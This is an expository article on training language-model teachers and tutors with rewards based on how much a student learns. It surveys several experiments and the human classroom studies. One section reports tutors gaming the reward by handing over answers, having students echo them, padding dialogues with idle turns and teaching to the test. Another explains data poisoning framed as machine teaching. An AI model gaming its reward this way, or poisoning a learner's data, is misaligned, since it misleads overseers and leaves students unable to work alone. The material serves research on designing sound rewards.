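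In another experiment, Cetin and colleagues compared the teacher rewarded for teaching with a second 7-billion-parameter teacher, trained in the usual way with rewards for correct answers. They trained a student on each teacher's output, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The usual teacher's student scored 38.60, below the 40.77 of a student that had only the reinforcement learning. Tidying the usual teacher's solutions with GPT-4.1-mini raised its student's score to 43.93. The student trained on explanations from the teacher rewarded for teaching scored 50.53. This comparison is closer to a test of the reward itself, although only the teacher rewarded for teaching had seen the solutions and DeepSeek-R1's examples.

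The explanations also worked for Countdown, a type of problem that the teacher had not trained on. The player has to combine several numbers to reach a target. Students that learned from the teacher's explanations did better than models trained on Countdown directly with reinforcement learning.

### Comprehension as a substitute for learning

This reward measures learning speed only indirectly, because the student that supplies it reads the explanation with its parameters fixed and so has no learning curve to measure. SOAR instead trained copies of its student for every reward.

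Cetin and colleagues checked whether comprehension predicts learning. Before the teacher's reinforcement learning began, they had it write 16 explanations for each question. They ranked each question's explanations by reward, grouped them by rank into 16 sets, and trained a new student on each set. The correlation between a set's rank and its student's score was above 0.89. This is good evidence that comprehension predicts final scores, but they didn't compare how quickly the 16 students improved.

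The substitute takes little computation. Writing the explanations took more than 90% of the teacher's training time, so scoring them added little time. Sakana AI, which developed the method, says that training the 32-billion-parameter student took less than a day on one machine.

### Preparing a teacher on students' unfinished work

In another common form of distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. The teacher therefore has to judge partial solutions that may already contain mistakes. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* that a model can be good at solving problems from the start but noticeably worse at continuing a solution that a student has started.

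The researchers compared three versions of a 4-billion-parameter teacher: the original model, one trained to solve problems from the start, and one trained to finish partial solutions that a student had written. Both kinds of training rewarded only correct final answers. Each teacher then taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had an average accuracy of 22.5% on eight mathematics tests. In one arrangement, the teacher only scored the student's tokens. In the other, it also sometimes took over for a short passage.

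| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy from the start | Teacher's accuracy from a student's partial solution | Student's accuracy, scores only | Student's accuracy, teacher also takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Trained to solve | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Trained on students' work | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Training the teacher to solve problems raised its accuracy by almost four points but did not help its student. A version trained on students' work taught better than this one, though it solved problems slightly less well. It also helped a smaller student whose work it had never seen.

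The third teacher had to perform in a different situation, but its reward was still a task return, since it depended on the teacher getting the answer right and not on the student learning. This makes training much simpler, because nobody has to measure a student's progress to calculate the reward.

Ma and colleagues also report that the student with the prepared teacher reached 47.7% after 16.4 hours on a graphics processor, while the best competing method reached 45.4% after 18.8 hours. These times do not include preparing the teachers.

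### Sherpa: a tutor for students with hidden preferences

An explanation written in advance can't respond to the student. In Sherpa, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to tutor a 1.7-billion-parameter one in conversation. The tutor first solves the problem privately, then sends the student up to ten messages. The student then attempts the same problem eight times with the conversation in its context. The tutor's reward is the student's accuracy on these attempts minus its accuracy without the conversation.

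A tutor has a reason to adapt only if different students respond to different kinds of help. Xu and colleagues first tried telling the student model which kind to accept, but it often generated complaints about the wrong kind and then kept solving the problem anyway. Models from three families also benefited from much the same teaching methods.

The researchers put two filters between the tutor and the student. The first blocks any message that contains the final answer, since a tutor could otherwise earn its reward by giving the answer away. The second blocks any message that doesn't fit the student's hidden preference for a particular kind of help. When a message is blocked, the tutor gets a scripted complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan, and has to infer the student's preference from it.

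Six of the seven types of student had this preference. Without tutoring, the student model solved 36% of the test problems. The table shows its accuracy after tutoring. The tutor in the bottom row was trained with the four familiar types of student, but not with the three new ones.

| Tutor | Messages that passed both gates | Gain from the first accepted message | Accuracy, four familiar types | Accuracy, three new types | Accuracy, all types |
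|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.6% | 4.1 points | 49.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% |
| Trained on students with no preference | 32.9% | 10.6 points | 54.8% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained on students who want subgoals | 54.7% | 23.4 points | 74.5% | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| Trained on four types | 57.4% | 24.7 points | 72.0% | 65.1% | 69.0% |

All three trained tutors got better at explaining, but the one trained on students with no preference got worse at passing the gates. A whole conversation with the untrained tutor raised the student's accuracy by 12.4 points, and a single accepted message from the tutor trained on four types of student raised it by more.

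A tutor trained only on students who wanted the problem divided into subgoals reached 68.2% (third row), so the gap between 52.0% and 69.0% is not clear evidence that a tutor needs varied students. The difference between 68.2% and 69.0% is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 2 points. Xu and colleagues think that dividing the problem into subgoals happens to suit the student model particularly well. The benefit of variety is clearer with the three new types, where the tutor trained on four types was ahead by five points.

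Training the tutor on varied students also helped when Xu and colleagues replaced the student model. A student from the Llama family reached 37.5% accuracy after being taught by an untrained tutor, 53.5% with the tutor trained on four types of student, and 33.1% with the tutor trained on students with no preference. The last tutor had apparently learned habits that suited its original student model but hindered the new one.

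The researchers also tried penalising the tutor for every message that a gate blocked. A small penalty made almost no difference, and a larger one lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 57.5%. At least in this experiment, rewarding the student's result worked better than adding rules about how to teach.

But Sherpa rewards a narrow result. The student's parameters never change, and it is tested on the problem it has just discussed, with the discussion still in its context. A high score shows that the conversation helped with that problem, but the student might still be unable to solve the next one alone.

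The students' preferences are also artificial, because another language model enforces them by applying written rules. A real pupil who prefers to compare two methods would still learn something from a clear explanation of one. Xu and colleagues asked 96 high-school teachers to compare replies from the trained and untrained tutors. Excluding ties, the teachers preferred the trained tutor's reply in 79.6% of cases. However, they judged single replies, and no pupils took part.

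### Weak teachers and temporary help

A teacher can help a student that is already better than the teacher at the task. In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write instructions for students with 7 or 8 billion. As in Sherpa, the reward was the student's score with the teacher's help minus its score without that help.

The reported relative gains are 98% on MATH-500, 45% on a set of school mathematics problems and 134% on a test of helpful and harmless replies. Accuracy can rise by 98% only if it starts at about half or less. Without this training, even much stronger teachers were unreliable. Instructions from a GPT-4o model made students slightly worse on two of the three tests. The student's parameters don't change in this method either, so the student needs new instructions for every problem.

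Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, did the reverse. Their student's parameters change and it takes the final test without help, but the teacher, an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5, receives no reward and never changes. The student learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task when all of its attempts fail or all succeed. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixture is

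1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

If a student succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 8% when p is 0.01 and 99% when p is 0.5. A useful hint therefore brings the student's chance of success close to one half. The student learns nothing from the attempts if a hint makes success certain, or if the task is impossible and there is no hint.

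Every ten training steps, the teacher reads the student's recent attempts and writes or revises advice for each type of task. It then compares the student's results on separate tasks with the new advice, the old advice and no advice, and chooses which to use. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the student reached a success rate of 93.9%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training. In mathematics, the student did better after 350 training steps than an earlier method with a fixed schedule of hints did after 1,100.

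The student did worse with careless help than with none. Its success rate in ALFWorld fell to 79.8% when the teacher's advice was used without being tested first. The rate was 86.0% when the student received advice on every task, apparently because it never practised alone. Ndousse and colleagues' students became dependent on experts in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each revision of the advice helped the student. They took copies of the student from several points in its training and trained them for 20 more steps with the new advice, the old advice or no advice. The new advice produced the best student every time. This comparison directly measures how much a teacher's latest decision speeds up learning. A designer could use it as the teacher's reward, although it would require extra training runs for every decision.

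### Do untrained models take the learner into account?

A language model never rewarded for teaching may still have learned something about it from its training text. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, using a task that psychologists had already used with people. A learner moves down through a network of circles, collecting the points in each one it visits. It knows only some of the connections between circles and takes the best route it knows. The teacher knows all the connections, sees the learner's route, and may reveal one connection.

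In one of the examples given to the models, the learner collects 4 points in total, ending on a circle worth 1. The circle before it also connects to a circle worth 3. The learner didn't use that connection, so it must not have known about it. Revealing the connection raises the learner's total to 6.

The best possible teacher makes this kind of inference for every connection x and picks the one with the highest value of

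sum over k of P(k | route) × [V(k and x) − V(k)]

where k is a set of connections the learner might know, and V is the most points it could collect with that knowledge. A much simpler method is to reveal the connection between the circles with the most points. This often works, but it fails when the learner already knows that connection or has no way to reach it.

Harootonian and colleagues gave the task to 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most scored close to the best possible teacher, and the formula above explained their choices better than the simpler methods did. People were more divided, as one group seemed to reason about the learner while another relied on shortcuts.

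Prompting the models to think about the learner did not reliably help. In some trials, the researchers first asked the models to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. In the earlier study, this had improved people's teaching, even after the step was removed. The models marked sensible connections but then taught no better, and some taught worse.

Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have achieved this good fit without working out what the learner knew, by learning a sophisticated shortcut that leads to the same choices. The instructions also helped the models, because they stated that the learner always takes the best route it knows and included several examples of good advice. With a real student, the teacher would have to find out for itself how that student learns.

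One of Xu and colleagues' comparisons is closer to that situation, because their tutors had to discover each student's preference. The reward for students' learning raised a small tutor to about the level of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger general model with no special training as a tutor. Students reached 69.0% with the small tutor and 70.1% with Gemini, which, unlike the small tutor, could reason at length before each reply.

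## Raising the measured gain without teaching

A learning-speed reward depends on a test, and training reinforces whatever raises the test score, whether or not the student learns. Sherpa's filter on answers and Cetin and colleagues' penalty on surprising explanations were both meant to prevent this. Private codes are one way to raise the score without teaching, and the table lists five more.

| What the teacher does | Why the reward goes up | Remedy | Evidence |
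|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer away | The student can repeat it in the test | Test a new problem, hide the teacher's words and penalise telling | Clear in experiments |
| Teaches to the test | The student practises only what the test covers | Use test tasks that the teacher has never met | Some signs in one experiment |
| Lowers the student's starting score | The same final score counts as a bigger gain | Measure the starting score before the teacher meets the student | Argument only |
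| Picks easy students | They would improve quickly with anyone | Assign students at random and count those who drop out | Argument only |
| Keeps the student dependent | The student does well while the teacher is there | Test the student alone, and again later | Partial |

### Paying a tutor for right answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to tutor an 8-billion-parameter one in mathematics. Later papers call the method TutorRL. The two models talk for up to 16 turns, and the student then tries the same problem again several times with the whole conversation in view. A third model judges the conversation and objects if the tutor gave the solution away or was unhelpful. The reward is

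s − λ × (1 if any judgement is an objection, otherwise 0)

where s is the share of the student's final attempts that are correct and λ is the size of the penalty. The researchers trained a separate tutor for each value of λ and tested it on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
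| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor trained without a penalty gave the solution three times as often as before training, and it also produced the largest gain. Tutors with low penalties often stated the solution outright or asked questions like "2+3=?" that left the student almost nothing to work out, even when instructed not to.

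The right penalty is hard to find because it depends on the student and the judge. Suppose a student gets the problem right 95% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% of the time after good teaching. Telling the answer then has an expected reward 0.35 higher than teaching. To make teaching the better choice, the penalty λ must be above 0.35 if the judge always detects telling, and above 0.7 if it detects telling only half the time. A weaker student or a harder problem would change these thresholds.

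A tutor that almost never gives the solution can also score poorly on this test. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a commercial tutoring model, gave the solution in 0.9% of dialogues and raised the student's success rate by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues think it may be too reluctant to help. They may be right, but this test can't confirm that because it gives full marks for a copied answer.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

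Macina and Sachan, who both worked on TutorRL, later joined Kapur in changing the test itself. Their method, which they describe in *The Assistance Dilemma*, sets three conditions:

1. **The test uses a new problem.** It needs the same method as the one in the lesson but has different numbers or a different story. For example, the tutor helps with the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034.
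2. **The student sees only its own notes.** The word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote, so the student can use only what it wrote itself.
3. **Telling has a price.** A judge checks whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether it handed over the solution. A tutor that fails either check gets −0.2, whatever the student learned.

The tutor fails the second check if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even if it phrases the hint as a question.

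If the tutor passes both checks, its reward is based on the normalised gain. Let p be the student's success rate on the new problem before the dialogue and q its rate afterwards, each measured over 16 attempts. Then

gain = (q − p) / (1 − p) if q is higher than p

gain = q − p otherwise

The gain is the fraction of the possible improvement that the student achieves, so a student that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and one that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 both have a gain of 0.5. The reward shrinks if the tutor writes or thinks at great length.

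The researchers then removed the conditions one at a time, training a new 4-billion-parameter tutor each time. The last column of the table uses recorded lessons in which human teachers taught language models playing the student. A scoring model compared the tutor's next message with the human teacher's message at the same point.

| Training | Gain on a new problem | Gain on the same problem | Dialogues in which the tutor handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
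|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% | 78% |
| No price on telling or mistakes | 0.23 | 0.38 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 0.39 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 0.40 | 47% | 56% |

(The 13% is unreliable, because 27% of that tutor's turns reached the student empty and 40% of its dialogues were cut short.)

The gain on a new problem hardly changes from row to row, although the tutors behaved very differently. The two checks halved how often the tutor handed over the solution. A designer who looked only at the learning gain would have no reason to prefer one tutor over another.

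Testing the student on a new problem and hiding the tutor's words stop the tutor from raising its score by telling, but telling doesn't lower the score either. The student can write down what it has heard, and its own notes stay visible in the test. The researchers conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". During training, the tutor holds 16 dialogues about each problem, and the method strengthens whatever the better-scoring dialogues have in common. If dialogues with and without telling score equally well, training doesn't push the tutor either way, so it keeps the strong habit of answering questions that language models start with.

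This also makes the third condition easier to set than TutorRL's penalty. Telling no longer raises the gain, so the penalty doesn't have to outweigh a higher gain, and the same −0.2 worked for tutors of four sizes. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a paper on a tutor for groups of medical students, reports a similar benefit from a hard limit. Its reward scores the quality of the tutor's messages and adds a separate penalty for serious failures, such as unsafe medical advice. Without that penalty, the tutor's rating for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while its rating for teaching strategy stayed at 8.3.

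The ablation used one training run per row and one model size, so the researchers say it identifies which behaviour each condition affects but doesn't establish that each condition is necessary. The gap between 31% and 61% is much too large to come from the choice of test problems, but another training run could give different figures. All the tutors also trained with the same frozen student.

The conditions didn't fully stop the tutors from giving away the solution either. After training, the tutors with 4, 9 and 14 billion parameters still did so in 25% to 32% of dialogues. The 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9%, the same as before training. One possible reason is that the judges in training and in the final test were different models and may have used different standards for what counts as giving away the solution.

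The evidence for teaching to the test is weaker. The tutor trained using a test on the same problem it had taught had the largest gain on that problem and the lowest rating against human teachers, but its students did about as well as other tutors' students on new problems. The researchers also used their own test to evaluate a TutorRL tutor. It beat its untrained version on the same problem (0.22 against 0.18) but not on a new one (0.13 against 0.14). This pattern is a concern for designers, though differences this small could be chance.

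### Echoes and idle turns

During development, the researchers saw tutors earn the reward in two other ways. Some gave the student the answer and had the student repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own notes. Others filled the dialogue with empty turns and were rewarded for whatever the student worked out by itself. The final correctness check therefore also fails tutors that dictate what the student should say or never engage with the problem.

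Idle turns can raise the measured gain because students improve when they get more time to write. The TutorRL tutor and an untrained model handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues, respectively, yet still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14 on new problems. Most competent tutors, including much larger commercial models, scored between 0.19 and 0.29. *The Assistance Dilemma* therefore treats the gain as a poor way to rank tutors and relies on outside tests instead.

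A designer could subtract the gain of a student that works alone for the same number of turns. The subtracted amount would grow with the length of the dialogue, so a tutor could no longer earn any reward by waiting.

### Estimating understanding at every turn

UCO, another method for training tutors, doesn't wait for a final test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, reward the tutor after each of its messages, partly for what they call cognitive progress. A stronger model writes five correct replies that the student could give next. The reward is then

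v × tanh(α × log P) + (1 − v) × (similarity − δ)

where P is the highest probability that the student assigns to any of the five replies, and similarity measures how close the student's actual reply comes to them. The weight v sets the balance between the two parts, α and δ are constants, and tanh keeps the first part between −1 and 1.

The formula doesn't by itself distinguish understanding from echoing, although Wei and colleagues present it as a way to do so. It measures the student's confidence after the message without subtracting its confidence before, so it rewards high confidence even when the message didn't raise it. It would also reward a message that gives away the next step, since that would make the correct reply more likely.

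The other part of the reward does more to discourage telling. It sorts hints into five levels of help, from an open question up to a worked example of a similar problem. At each turn, the method finds the level that makes the student most likely to reply correctly and sets the target one level below it. The tutor earns at least half a point for hitting the target and loses more the further it misses.

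| Reward | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30.2 points | 12.9% |
| Without the progress part | 28.6 points | 15.6% |
| Without the hint levels | 23.5 points | 20.2% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule about how much help to give. UCO was only slightly better than the TutorRL tutor it was compared with, which had λ at 1.25. Wei and colleagues describe the drop in leaked solutions from 15.1% to 12.9% as 14.6 percentage points, but it is 2.2 points, or 14.6% of the earlier rate. They used TutorRL's test, in which students attempt the same problem with the conversation still in view, so the results don't measure how much the students could have done alone.

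### Independent work disappears

The reward in *The Assistance Dilemma* does not specify any teaching technique, so changes in how the tutor teaches show which techniques the reward favours. In the 27-billion-parameter tutor, requests for the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of all teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. These changes make sense because only reasoning in the student's own words carries over to the test.

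But the trained tutor never assigned independent work. Teachers normally reduce their help as a pupil improves, and the benefit appears over many later problems. Here, each dialogue covered one problem and ended with the reward. Suppose that leaving the student to work alone lowers the gain on the current problem by 0.05 and raises the gain on each of the next ten by 0.02. The net gain over all eleven problems is 0.15, but a reward based only on the current problem includes just the 0.05 loss.

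The experiment shows that a short-sighted reward can remove the teaching that would have made the student independent, but no one has shown a tutor deliberately keeping a student dependent in order to be needed. A longer episode, as in Kim and colleagues' sessions, would in principle fix the short-sighted reward, but the student would have to remember its earlier lessons, which a frozen language model can't do.

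Training the student can also encourage dependence. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, rewarded a student for reaching a correct solution while talking to a teacher that held the answer or could check the student's work. The student became better at using feedback, and training on mathematics also helped it use feedback on programming problems. This skill is useful, but it's different from being able to solve the problem alone. The reward also encourages the student to get the answer out of the teacher.

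### When people practise with help

Help can make people perform much better while they learn less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam question resembled one of the practice problems.

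The researchers divided the classes into three groups for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. The third had a version of GPT-4 whose instructions included the solutions and common mistakes, and told it to give hints but not the answer. For each version, the score in the table is the first group's average plus the version's estimated effect, where 1 is a perfect score.

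| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Chat that gave hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The version with hints more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it had exam scores statistically indistinguishable from those of students who used books and notes. A reward based on practice scores would have been high for both versions.

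Pupils using the ordinary chat most often asked it for the answer, and its answers were right only about half the time. But wrong answers don't seem to explain the harm. Where the chat made more errors of logic, practice scores fell sharply, but exam scores on the matching questions didn't fall significantly further. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the chat as a crutch. Pupils also misjudged the effects. Those with the ordinary chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done better in the exam. So asking students how much they have learned would be a poor substitute for testing them.

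Other experiments have found that help can improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests they took without it, and the benefit was still there a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. So a high score with help can accompany more learning, less learning or no difference, and only a test without help can distinguish these cases.

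### Starting scores and easy students

A teacher rewarded for a student's improvement would get a higher reward by first making the student worse. Nobody has reported this in an experiment, perhaps because most designs make it impossible. *The Assistance Dilemma* measures the student's starting score before any dialogue, so the tutor can't influence it.

The danger would return if a designer used the normalised gain repeatedly with a student that remembers, taking a new starting score before each lesson. Suppose a bad lesson lowers the student's score from 0.8 to 0.6, and a good one restores it to 0.8. The first lesson earns −0.2 and the second earns (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the teacher gains 0.3 in total even though the student's score is back where it started. With plain differences in score, the loss and the recovery cancel. The simplest remedy is to measure the starting score once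 and compare every later score with it.

The formula would also give a teacher a reason to choose strong students. It magnifies a lucky rise in the test score but not an unlucky fall, and it magnifies most for students with scores near the maximum. With 16 attempts per test, a student whose true success rate stays at 0.7 would earn its teacher an average of about 0.11 by chance alone, compared with about 0.01 for a student that stays at 0.2. The tutors in the experiment couldn't exploit this because they didn't choose their problems or students, and the researchers left out new problems that the student already solved more than three quarters of the time.

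Other measures have the same weakness. A demonstrator rewarded for how quickly students reach a threshold would pick students just below it, but random assignment prevents this. One rewarded for the class average might drive away the slowest students, but counting the students who leave prevents that.

### Fast learning of the wrong thing

Even an accurate test measures only whether the student has reached the target, and the target may be bad. For example, the coffee seller who wanted the robot to use too much coffee counts as a good teacher by this standard.

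Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that the best way to corrupt a learner's training data is the solution to a machine teaching problem. This kind of attack is known as data poisoning. The attacker starts with the original data D₀ and looks for altered data D that will

minimise R(θ) + E(D, D₀)

where θ is what the learner learns from D, R measures how far θ is from what the attacker wants, and E measures how much the attacker had to change. Mei and Zhu describe "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker". A teacher looks for the shortest lesson, and an attacker for the smallest alteration, which is also the hardest to notice.

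They tested this on several real data sets. In one, the attacker wanted a wine-judging program to rely on alcohol content alone. The calculated attack achieved this with a total effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method. In another, the attacker wanted to hide the warming trend in a century of records showing how many days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year. If effort is measured as the total number of days altered, the best attack changes the record for a single year.

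These attacks assume that the attacker knows exactly how the learner learns, as machine teaching usually does. Zhu and colleagues point out that defenders can use the same calculation to find which data an attacker would most want to alter.

Checking that everything the teacher says is correct helps only partly. A seller could demonstrate only on mornings when its own brand is the one on the shelf, and the robot would learn to prefer that brand without seeing anything false. A reward for learning speed doesn't measure whether what the student learns is true or worth learning, and faster learning is an improvement only when it is both.

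### Rewarding the student's own later success

Many of these problems would shrink if the teacher's reward depended on how well the student later did its own tasks alone. The teacher wouldn't benefit from giving an answer that was no use later or from making the student dependent on its help. It couldn't prepare the student for a particular test if it didn't know which tasks would come up. False lessons would also tend to lower the reward, since a robot that believes the hot plate is safe will eventually damage itself. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether the student can apply the topic elsewhere.

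The main difficulty is that this would take many students. Suppose a way of teaching raises later scores by 0.25 standard deviations, as AI access did for Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, a researcher would need about 250 students with the teaching and 250 without it. Reinforcement learning involves thousands of such comparisons, so with people it would have to rely on faster measures and use the delayed test only as an occasional check. Artificial students are easier to supply in these numbers, but they have to keep what they learn from one lesson to the next.

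Later success also depends on talent and luck, so the teacher would still gain by choosing talented students. The reward also depends only on how well the student does, and leaves out any harm to others. A teacher could receive the full reward for a robot that does its task well by taking coffee from the neighbours' cupboard.
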